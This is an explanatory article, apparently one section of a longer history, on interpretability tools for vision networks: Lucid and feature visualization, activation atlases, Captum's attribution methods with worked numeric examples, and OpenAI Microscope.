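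One alternative is to study combinations of neurons. If a layer has 528 channels, its activations at one position are a point in a 528-dimensional space, with each channel as one axis. An interesting pattern could lie along any direction in that space, not only along an axis. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as the axes, but later work by Bau, Zhou and colleagues found the axes meaningful more often. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized random directions and found many interpretable, though a smaller share than among single neurons. Some sums of neurons also made sense. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. They concluded that they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions.

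Later work learned such directions from data. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Some of the learned directions split polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Others were curve detectors for angles that the known curve neurons did not cover. No one could have found these by looking at neurons one at a time, even with better pictures. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the approach to the parallel branches inside InceptionV1's modules.

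### Inside the library

Lucid divides the method into parts that a user can change separately. The objective specifies what to draw, the parameterization how to store the image, and the transforms which random changes the picture must survive. A render loop runs the optimization. All of them have default settings, so drawing one channel of InceptionV1 takes three lines once the library is loaded:

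```
model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The first line selects InceptionV1 from Lucid's collection, and the second loads the trained network. The third specifies channel 476 of module 4a. The label "pre_relu" refers to the channel's value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. The starting noise may give the channel a negative value. If the optimizer used the value after replacement, the gradient would be zero and give it no direction to follow.

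The render loop then runs for 512 steps. In each step, it converts the stored waves into an image, applies a new random transformation, runs the network and computes the objective. It then sends the gradient back through these operations to the stored numbers, and Adam adjusts them. At the end, Lucid displays the image and prints the score, which was 1,151 in the tutorial's run.

Lucid lets researchers add objectives together, so they can see what two detectors produce jointly without writing new optimization code. In the tutorial, an image optimized for channel 465 alone scores 1,785. An image optimized for channels 465 and 476 together scores 2,312, about four-fifths of the total the two channels reach separately.

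Being able to swap parameterizations made more unusual experiments possible. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gave each pixel an opacity, placed the image over a new random background at every step, and rewarded transparency. Areas that make little difference to a neuron should then become transparent, whereas an ordinary image cannot show which areas those are. The same article painted textures onto a three-dimensional rabbit by rendering it from a random angle at each step and passing the gradient back through the renderer.

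Version 0.3 of Lucid gave 27 vision networks a common interface. To draw a channel of InceptionV4 instead of InceptionV1, a user changes only the model and layer names in the call. This made it practical to check whether a finding held only for InceptionV1. That was a concern because *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes that network's neurons as unusually meaningful, for reasons that are unknown.

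Users could also import their own networks by saving them in a file that included the size of the input image, the name of the input, the names of the outputs, and the range of pixel values the network expects. Some networks expect values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. If the range is wrong, Lucid runs without an error but draws the wrong pictures. Lucid's guide to importing models calls this mistake the most common cause of bugs in feature visualization.

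Each of the main articles came with notebooks that ran in Google's Colab, which ran the code on Google's computers and provided a free graphics processor. Without Colab, a reader who wanted to draw what a neuron responds to needed a graphics processor and a working installation of TensorFlow. Installing TensorFlow was awkward because it had separate packages for machines with and without graphics processors. According to Lucid's documentation, the library could not simply require one of them, because it might conflict with the version a user already had.

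The notebooks also made the articles easier to check. A reader who doubted a picture could run the same code on another channel or switch off the random transformations. But the notebooks depended on Colab and TensorFlow 1, and both kept changing after Lucid's developers had moved on to other work.

### *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the Distill article that accompanied Lucid's release, combined the pictures with activations and attribution to show how the network processed a particular photograph. Its simplest tool, the semantic dictionary, lists the most active channels at a chosen position in a photograph and shows the picture for each. Drawing every channel in a layer takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so the notebooks came with ready-made sheets of pictures for InceptionV1.

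The article uses pictures instead of verbal labels because labels lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several channels that a person would label "floppy ear", but they respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings.

Attribution then estimates how each channel affects the result. According to Olah and Satyanarayan's announcement, the floppy ear that raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" also raises that of "beagle". The article's diagrams also trace contributions between inner layers, so a reader can click on the ear channel and see which earlier channels feed it and which later ones it supports. These contributions are estimated from the gradient, so they are less reliable for large changes to a channel.

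Module 4d also produces 103,488 activations for one photograph, too many for anyone to read, so the article reduces them with non-negative matrix factorization. It arranges the activations in a table with 196 rows, one for each position in the 14 by 14 grid, and 528 columns, one for each channel. It then finds a small number of groups that together approximate the table. Each group has a map of where it is active and a set of channel weights. With six groups, the maps and weights contain 196 × 6 + 6 × 528 = 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original. Feature visualization can draw each group's weights as a single picture, so a reader looks at six pictures instead of hundreds.

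Each photograph needs its own set of groups. Any grouping also discards some information, so the user has to choose whether to factorize the activations, which preserves what the network detected, or the attributions, which preserves what contributed to its answer.

The article discusses whether these displays can be trusted. They depend on the assumption that a neuron means much the same thing in different images and that its picture captures this meaning, which fails for polysemantic neurons. They also rely on attribution, and recent studies had found many attribution methods unreliable. The article argues that attribution between neighbouring layers is well founded because the calculation there is close to linear. That argument follows from how the network works, but the article also relies on the team's impression that attribution from high-level channels had been more consistent than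 attribution from pixels. Later experiments tested such methods more strictly.

### Activation atlases

A semantic dictionary covers one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (March 2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped what a whole layer represents. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each as a list of several hundred numbers. They used a program called UMAP to place these lists on a flat map, with similar ones near each other. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and drew a picture of each average.

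To draw an average, they needed an objective for a combination of channels. Let v be the average and h the activations that the picture produces. They multiplied the dot product h · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, by a power of the cosine similarity between h and v. The cosine similarity favours pictures that activate the channels in the right proportions. Without it, the optimizer can raise the dot product by making a few channels very active, even if the overall mixture is wrong.

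The map of module 4c has animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, legs and the ground under the legs. The ground turns into beaches and then open water. People and text are on the opposite side. Comparing maps across layers shows that later layers can combine concepts that were separate earlier. In module 4c, sand and water are separate areas that both support the category "sandbar", and by module 5b a single area contains both.

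The atlas has several weaknesses, which its makers acknowledge. It can show only what occurs in the sampled photographs. Its layout depends on the UMAP settings and the grid size, and a coarse grid may average away an important pattern. Maps of different layers don't line up. Neither do maps of slightly different networks, so researchers can't compare them to see what a change in training did. Averaging also hides how individual neurons combine, the question that polysemantic units had raised.

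An atlas can also cover a single category. In a Google blog post, Carter (2019) describes the atlas for "red fox" as showing pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The atlas for "great white shark" includes something that looks like a baseball. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues guessed that one detector responds to both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

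Unlike most interpretations of such pictures, this one led to a testable prediction. The researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph that the network labelled "grey whale", and the label changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label became "baseball".

They then tried ten such patches from their comparisons of categories, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant category. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five photographs, or about half when the team could choose the best corner and size for each. They tested patches of random noise to make sure the effect didn't come merely from covering part of the picture.

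This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because a person used the atlas to predict a mistake and then produced it. It doesn't show how much of the atlas is equally reliable. The team tested one network, and many comparisons of categories yielded no working patch. Noodles were less effective at making the network mistake a frying pan for a wok, as their position on the map had suggested. Computer-optimized patches fool networks far more often, but finding them doesn't require anyone to understand what the network has confused.

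## Captum: tracing an output back to its inputs, 2019–2021

Captum is a library for finding which parts of an input led to a network's output, such as which parts of a photograph led it to mistake a husky for a wolf. Lucid can show what the network's neurons detect, but it can't trace a particular output back to the input. Facebook launched Captum, whose name is Latin for "comprehension", on 10 October 2019, together with version 1.3 of its framework PyTorch (PyTorch, 2019).

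### Many methods behind one interface

Eleven researchers and engineers at Facebook AI wrote the paper on the library, *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020). It explains that collections of attribution methods already existed, including DeepExplain, Alibi and InterpretML, but did not support PyTorch sufficiently. Most research on understanding models also concerned images, and code written for images was often difficult to adapt to other kinds of data.

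Facebook used Captum internally before releasing it, PyTorch product manager Joe Spisak told VentureBeat (*Facebook's Captum brings explainability to machine learning*). A Facebook page combines text, audio, video and links, and the team wanted to know why models that process all of these made their predictions. Captum's *Introduction* lists three groups of intended users: developers improving a model, researchers inventing interpretability methods, and engineers running a finished model in a product, who might want to explain to people why a particular film was recommended to them.

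Lucid offered essentially one method, feature visualization, with many interchangeable settings, and its ready-made models were all vision networks. Captum offered many published methods and no pictures of neurons, and a port of Lucid that began inside the project was never finished. Captum's methods take any PyTorch model that meets their requirements, and all of them follow the same pattern:

```
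method = IntegratedGradients(model)
attribution = method.attribute(photo, target=340)
```

Here 340 is ImageNet's number for "zebra". To try another method, a user changes the name in the first line. This let researchers compare a new method with established ones without having to get several separate programs running, which Alber's survey had described as a problem.

Captum groups its methods into three kinds. Primary attribution measures how much each input contributes to the model's output, layer attribution measures how much each neuron in an inner layer contributes to the output, and neuron attribution measures how much each input contributes to the activation of one inner neuron.

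### Integrated gradients

A simple way to divide an output is to multiply each input by its entry in the gradient. This works for a model that just adds up weighted inputs, because each product is then exactly what that input contributed. In a deep network it can fail badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. A network that is already certain about a photograph can be flat in the same way.

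Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked at Google, proposed measuring the gradient along a whole path instead of only at its end. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It runs in a straight line to the actual input x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input i the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

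The integral is the average gradient with respect to that input as α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the flat function above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the total change in the output:

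Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This follows from dividing the path into tiny steps. In each step, the output changes by the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient for that input times the distance it moved. Adding up one input's products over all the steps gives its attribution, so the attributions of all the inputs add up to the total change in the output.

A small example shows the difference this makes. Take

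f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

at the point (2, 3), where f is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 2. Gradient times input therefore gives 2 × 3 = 6 to x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 to x₂. These sum to 12, twice the output.

With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follows the path (2α, 3α). Along this path, the gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1. The attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the true change in the output, 6.

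A computer approximates the integral by sampling the path. With five steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, α is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. These values average 0.6 instead of 0.5, so each attribution comes out as 3.6 and the sum as 7.2. Captum can report the error as the convergence delta, which its source code defines as the sum of the attributions minus the true change in the output. Here it is 7.2 − 6 = 1.2.

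| Calculation for f = x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| The same with five right-endpoint steps | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With n steps of this kind, the error in the example is 6/n, so 20 steps reduce it to 0.3, or 5% of the total. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually kept the error within 5% on real networks, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the default is 50 steps with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule that chooses sampling points and weights for greater accuracy. For the function in the example, the only error left is rounding.

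A small delta confirms only the total. Errors in individual attributions can cancel out, and the delta cannot reveal a poor baseline.

### The choice of baseline

The last row of the table uses a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), so the path is (1 + α, 1 + 2α). For x₁ and x₂ respectively, the average gradients are 2 and 1.5, the distances are 1 and 2, and the attributions are 2 and 3. The two inputs tied with the zero baseline, but x₂ ranks first with this one. Both results satisfy completeness because each pair of attributions sums to the change in output from its own baseline, which is from 0 to 6 in the first case and from 1 to 6 in the second.

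For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero and that contains no signal. A low score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and traces of that alteration could then appear in the attributions. They prefer a black image, though they note that random noise would also qualify.

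With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them. A zebra's black stripes would be blank on the heat map even if the network depended on them.

Captum uses a baseline of zero if the user doesn't supply one, but for many image networks zero isn't black. In Captum's GoogLeNet tutorial, the program subtracts the average colour of the training photographs from every pixel, so zero is a medium grey. A user who wants a black baseline has to put a black image through the same conversion.

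### Axioms in place of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients mainly for its mathematical properties. They had considered testing attribution methods by experiment, for example by changing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score falls. But the score may fall just because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. They concluded that none of the experiments they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or an unnatural picture.

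They therefore listed axioms, or properties that any good method should have. One, sensitivity, requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets some credit. Gradient times input violates this axiom on the flat function above. Another, implementation invariance, requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. They also proved that among all methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that have the same role and the same value.

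Later proofs derived integrated gradients from other sets of axioms, including those in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these proofs strengthen the case for the method but points out that each one considers only certain kinds of method, chosen in advance. The axioms also don't specify a baseline, so the user has to choose one, and as the product example shows, that choice can change which input ranks first.

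The 2017 paper included some practical evidence. On GoogLeNet, the heat maps picked out distinctive features of objects better than gradient times input did, judged by eye. A chemistry model was a more convincing case because the attributions helped the researchers find a fault that they could confirm by other means. Several atoms in a molecule received exactly the same attribution although they had different neighbours, and the researchers found that the network's design was not fully combining the features of atoms and bonds.

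### DeepLift

Integrated gradients runs the network once per step. DeepLift, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), needs only about one forward and one backward pass. It compares each neuron's activation for the input with its activation for the baseline. On the way back through the network, it replaces the gradient of each nonlinear step with a ratio:

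multiplier = change in the step's output / change in the step's input

In the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, −1/−2 = 0.5, even though the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Carrying this multiplier back to x gives x an attribution of 1, the same as integrated gradients.

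The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compared two small networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLift also gives 1.5 and −0.5 for network A, but 2 and −1 for network B. DeepLift's ratios depend on how the calculation is arranged, so it fails implementation invariance. This matters most when comparing two trained versions of a model, because a difference between their heat maps may come from how the weights are arranged rather than from a difference in what the models do.

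DeepLift suits large batches of inputs for which 50 passes each would be too slow. If a network consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs, adds no constants, and has a baseline of zero, every multiplier equals the ordinary gradient, so DeepLift gives the same result as gradient times input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) credits this relationship to Ancona and colleagues. Captum implements only the ratio rule above, known as Rescale, and applies it only to a list of common nonlinear steps. A model with an unusual step needs extra code, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*.

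### Shapley values and occlusion

Some methods change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. They don't use gradients, so they also work on models that have none, such as decision trees.

Shapley values come from the theory of dividing a team's earnings among its members. To compute them, the program starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes in the output. Since the order affects the result, the program averages over all orders. For x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), whichever input comes first changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 6. Averaging the two orders gives each input 3, the same as integrated gradients.

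Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path and raising x₂ alone would never increase the output. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

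A photograph's inputs can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so Shapley-value sampling averages over a few random orders. Even one order takes 150,528 runs for an InceptionV1 image if every pixel value is a separate input, so users normally group pixels into regions. With 50 regions and 20 orders, the method takes about 1,000 runs. It is a reasonable choice for a model with a few dozen inputs, such as the columns of a table, especially if the inputs interact.

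The credits from any single order already add up to the full change in the output, so a correct total doesn't show that the user has sampled enough orders. In the product example, a program that tried only one randomly chosen order would give 6 to one input and 0 to the other, and chance would determine which input got the 6.

Occlusion is simpler. The program covers a rectangular patch of the picture with the baseline colour, records how far the score falls, then moves the patch and repeats, averaging the results where patches overlap. A 32 × 32 pixel patch that moves 16 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 image has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, and each requires one run of the model. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* recommends occlusion for data such as images, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. Non-specialists can follow the method easily because each value shows how far the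 score fell when the program hid that part of the picture.

Occlusion fails when two parts of a picture can substitute for each other. If a network needs to see only one of a dog's ears, hiding either ear leaves the score unchanged, and neither gets any credit. Occlusion gives too much credit with x₁ · x₂, where replacing either number with zero removes the whole output, so each gets 6 and the sum is again 12. Covering part of a photograph with a grey rectangle also produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to testing by removing pixels.

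### Credit for inner neurons

Pixels are often a poor unit of explanation, and a user may prefer to know which neurons in a middle layer mattered. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended integrated gradients to inner neurons in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). Their measure, conductance, is the part of the attribution that passes through a given neuron y:

conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

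Suppose a network computed the same product x₁ · x₂ as u²/4 − v²/4, where u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ are hidden neurons. At (2, 3), u is 5 and v is −1. From a baseline of zero, the conductance of u is 25/4 = 6.25 and that of v is −0.25, for a total of 6. Most of the output therefore passes through u, while v slightly reduces it.

Computing the formula directly requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) gives an equivalent form that avoids this. The sum over inputs is the rate at which y changes along the path, so a program can record y at each step and multiply each change by ∂F/∂y. Captum uses this form, which takes about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients.

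Kokhlikyan and colleagues tried layer conductance on a small network that predicts house prices in Boston. For the ten neurons in its last layer, the conductance scores were similar to the learned weights. Some agreement was likely because the output is a weighted sum of those neurons, so the result mainly shows that the code works. Conductance is more useful in earlier layers, where no single weight connects a neuron to the output.

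### Averaging over noise

Heat maps from gradients are often speckled, because the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical pictures. Captum's NoiseTunnel makes several copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and runs the chosen attribution method on each copy. It can return the average of the maps (SmoothGrad) or the average of their squares, which hides whether a pixel counted for or against the label. It can also return their variance (VarGrad), which is highest where the attributions change most from copy to copy.

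NoiseTunnel multiplies the computation the chosen method needs by the number of noisy copies. In its launch announcement, PyTorch combined NoiseTunnel with integrated gradients on ten copies, which would take 500 forward and backward passes at Captum's current default of 50 steps. Averaging helps when a map is too speckled to read, but the smoother map isn't necessarily more accurate, because averaging removes fine detail whether or not the network used it.

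| Method | Runs of the model for one picture | Backward pass | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | Yes | No |
| DeepLift | About 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 1 per step | Yes | Yes |
| Layer conductance | 1 per step | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley-value sampling | Regions × orders | No | Yes |
| Occlusion | 1 per patch position | No | Yes |
| NoiseTunnel | Chosen method × noisy copies | As chosen method | As chosen method |

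### Memory and speed

Integrated gradients needs a separate version of the input for every step. Processing them all at once is fast but can exhaust a graphics processor's memory. In one test, Kokhlikyan and colleagues used 2,990 steps on a single image of 224 by 224 pixels. The versions of the image alone would take up about 1.8 gigabytes at the usual precision, and the network's activations for each version need far more. Captum splits the steps into smaller batches, processes them one after another and adds up the results, so the number of steps is limited by time rather than memory.

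Feature ablation replaces inputs with the baseline, one at a time or in groups. Each run is often too small to keep a processor busy, so Captum can test several replacements in one batch. It can also divide the work among several processors.

The timings below are in seconds, for one picture on a machine with up to eight processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. VGG19 is an image classifier. The last row comes from *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the paper, and is for a network based on ResNet-101 that assigns a category to every part of a 640-by-958-pixel picture.

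| Calculation | One graphics processor | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation, VGG19 | 140.4 | 38.4 | 22.0 |
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 41.6 | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-101 | 90.5 | 32.1 | 21.5 |

Eight processors made feature ablation 6.4 times as fast but integrated gradients on VGG19 only 2.8 times as fast. The integrated gradients test used about 60 times the default number of steps. If time is proportional to steps, a calculation on VGG19 with the default number would take under a second on one processor, so most users studying single photographs would not need more. Extra processors matter more to a company that wants attributions for thousands of inputs.

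### Infidelity and sensitivity

Captum offered many methods, and users needed a way to choose among them. Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that visual explanations can mislead and that people judge them subjectively. Captum 0.3, released in November 2020, added two numerical measures from a 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues.

Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts what happens when the input changes. Let Φ be a list of attributions expressed as slopes, without the final multiplication by the input, and let I be a random change to subtract from the input. Then

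infidelity = average over I of (I · Φ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²

Lower infidelity scores are better, but a user can reverse the ranking of two methods by choosing larger changes to the input. For x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2), while integrated gradients from zero gives average slopes of (1.5, 1). Subtracting 0.1 from both inputs lowers the output by 0.49. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.5, much closer than the 0.25 predicted by integrated gradients. Subtracting (2, 3), which sets both inputs to zero, lowers the output by 6. Integrated gradients predicts exactly 6, while the gradient predicts 12.

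Maximum sensitivity measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Captum samples random inputs within a small distance of the original and reports the largest change in the attributions relative to their original size. If two almost identical photographs get very different heat maps, the maps are hard to trust. But a method that returned the same map for every input would have a perfect score of zero, so stability alone is not evidence that an explanation is correct.

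### Captum Insights

Captum Insights was a visual tool built on the library that let users browse many examples without writing code for each. Tucker Hart wrote the first prototype. The tool ran inside a notebook or as a separate web application. Users could sample inputs from a dataset, filter them by category or show only those the model had got wrong, and choose a label and an attribution method. The tool displayed photographs with heat maps and coloured each word of a text according to whether it counted for or against the label.

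Insights also added up the contributions from each type of input. In the paper's example, a model answers written questions about pictures, and Insights shows how much the question and the picture each contributed to an answer. This can reveal that a model relies on the wording of the question and barely uses the picture, which a heat map of the picture alone could hide.

At launch, Insights supported only integrated gradients. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.2 added five more methods and support for Google's Colab, and version 0.3.1 let users compare several models side by side. The developers later decided to drop Insights, but Captum itself continued.

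### Version 0.4 and testing for concepts

All the methods described so far give credit to pixels, words or neurons. To learn from them whether a network recognizes zebras by their stripes, someone has to look through many heat maps and judge whether the stripes are what made areas bright. Version 0.4, which piwheels' *captum* dates to 7 July 2021, added Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for testing such an idea directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) had introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

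The user defines a concept by collecting examples, and the method then works as follows:

1. Run the network on pictures of the concept, such as striped textures, and on random pictures, and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector.
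3. For each photograph of a zebra, use the gradient to calculate whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the score for "zebra".
4. Report the proportion of zebra photographs for which it would.

*Feature Visualization* had not settled how to choose meaningful directions among a layer's neurons. With TCAV, a person makes that choice by supplying examples. Kim and colleagues checked some of the directions by generating pictures that strongly activated them, much as Lucid does for neurons. The direction for "knitted texture", for instance, produced knitted patterns.

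Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In tests on GoogLeNet and a later network, they confirmed that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". They also found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had a category for gender.

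Captum's *TCAV Image* repeats the zebra test on GoogLeNet with 120 pictures per concept and 50 photographs of zebras. Against one random set, stripes scored 1.00 in all three layers tested. Against another, they scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, so at most one of the 50 photographs gave the opposite result in any layer. Stripes also scored far higher than dots or zigzags, which makes it less likely that the network was responding to bold patterns in general.

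The score measures only how often the effect is positive, so a tiny effect in every photograph would give 1.00, just as a large one would. A score of 1.00 therefore doesn't mean that stripes are the main reason for the label, and Captum reports the size of the effect separately for this reason. The tutorial also uses four random sets, far fewer than the 500 repetitions in the original paper, so it is more an illustration of the significance test than a real one. TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks to collect examples of.

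Captum's version also works on text. Meta AI (2021) describes an experiment in which the developers tested a model that judges whether a film review is favourable, using positive adjectives as the concept. Positive adjectives scored significantly higher than each of five sets of neutral words in both layers they examined.

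## OpenAI Microscope: a public catalogue of neurons, 2020–2021

OpenAI Microscope, a website that opened in April 2020, displayed ready-made images of what neurons in several vision networks respond to. With Lucid, researchers had to run code and wait a few minutes for such images. Microscope also let anyone link to a particular neuron. Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter were the main contributors, and Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah also worked on it. Carter and Olah, who had started Distill while at Google, were by then at OpenAI.

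### What the catalogue contained

OpenAI's announcement, *Microscope*, gives the number of networks as eight in its first paragraph and nine further down, without explaining the difference. VentureBeat repeated the figure of nine, and InfoQ repeated eight. The higher count may include a second version of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) mentions this version, which was trained on photographs of places.

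OpenAI called these networks "model organisms", after the few species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study in great depth. Even this small selection had hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the collection contained millions of images.

Visitors chose a location in a network and a technique for examining it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks*, the site compared the location to where you point a microscope and the technique to the lens you attach. A location could be a whole layer or one of the hundreds of units in it, and most techniques worked at only one of these levels. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists four:

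| Technique | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | An artificial image that strongly activates the unit |
| DeepDream | An image that exaggerates what the network detects |
| Dataset examples | The pieces of training photographs that activate the unit most |
| Synthetic tuning | A plot of the unit's responses to artificial test patterns |

Synthetic tuning comes from neuroscience. To study a curve detector, for example, a researcher can draw the same curve at many angles and plot the response to each. Training photographs can't easily show the effect of angle alone, because they differ in many other ways.

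A unit's web address contained the network's name, the layer and the unit's number. For example, the address of one curve detector in InceptionV1 contained "inceptionv1", "mixed3b_0" and "379". Researchers shorten this to 3b:379.

### Why OpenAI drew everything in advance

Other researchers could already make the same pictures with Lucid and the networks, which were free to use, but drawing neurons one at a time was tedious. OpenAI's first argument for the catalogue was that it cut the wait for a picture from minutes to seconds. The team considered this speed essential to its discovery of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smoother texture on the other.

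*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a type of neuron the team had not expected. The researchers found 15 of them in module 3a of InceptionV1 and checked them with optimized images, photographs and artificial patterns. One photograph that activated them showed a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background, and another showed an MP3 player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen. When the researchers rotated an artificial pattern, each neuron responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. They seem to be used mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in the next module most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries.

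Fast browsing is probably most useful for finding features like this, since it is hard to search for a pattern that nobody has thought of. But OpenAI's evidence for the benefit is its own experience, and the discovery came before the public site. *Zoom In*, the first essay in Distill's series on circuits, described the detectors on 10 March 2020, so the team was presumably already browsing the pictures internally.

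OpenAI also wanted readers to be able to check claims about neurons by following a link. A link shows exactly which network an author means, and OpenAI joked in the announcement that there were five versions of InceptionV1 to confuse. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later ran into this problem, because it was meant to study the exact network from the circuits series but used Lucent's PyTorch port. The port had small differences from the TensorFlow original in one layer, and they significantly changed how the network behaved. Two people could therefore both write "3b:379" and be studying neurons that respond differently.

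The third argument was that drawing every neuron systematically can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. That is a lot for a student, although interpretability otherwise needs little computing power compared with much of machine learning. Some newcomers used the site. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, from about October 2021, mentions Microscope as the place to look at results. The participant in an AI safety course who wrote it still wanted to make the pictures independently, and wrote a short program to do so.

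### The car detector

OpenAI illustrated the value of links with the example of one researcher telling another that unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). A reader could open the three units' pages and check whether the pictures and photographs showed cars, wheels and windows. The photographs might also show that one of the units responds to something else.

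"Built from" is also a claim about the weights connecting the three units, which none of the techniques in the table shows. *Zoom In* linked its car diagram to a separate weight explorer on Google's storage service. A convolution connects two channels through a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A wheel detected at the bottom of the grid raises the car detector's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

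The car detector responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, as in an upright car. The diagram also links to a third unit in module 4b, number 491, which the one-sentence version leaves out. The weights are slightly simplified, because many connections in InceptionV1 pass through two filters with a ReLU between them, and the essay multiplies the two sets of weights together and ignores the ReLU.

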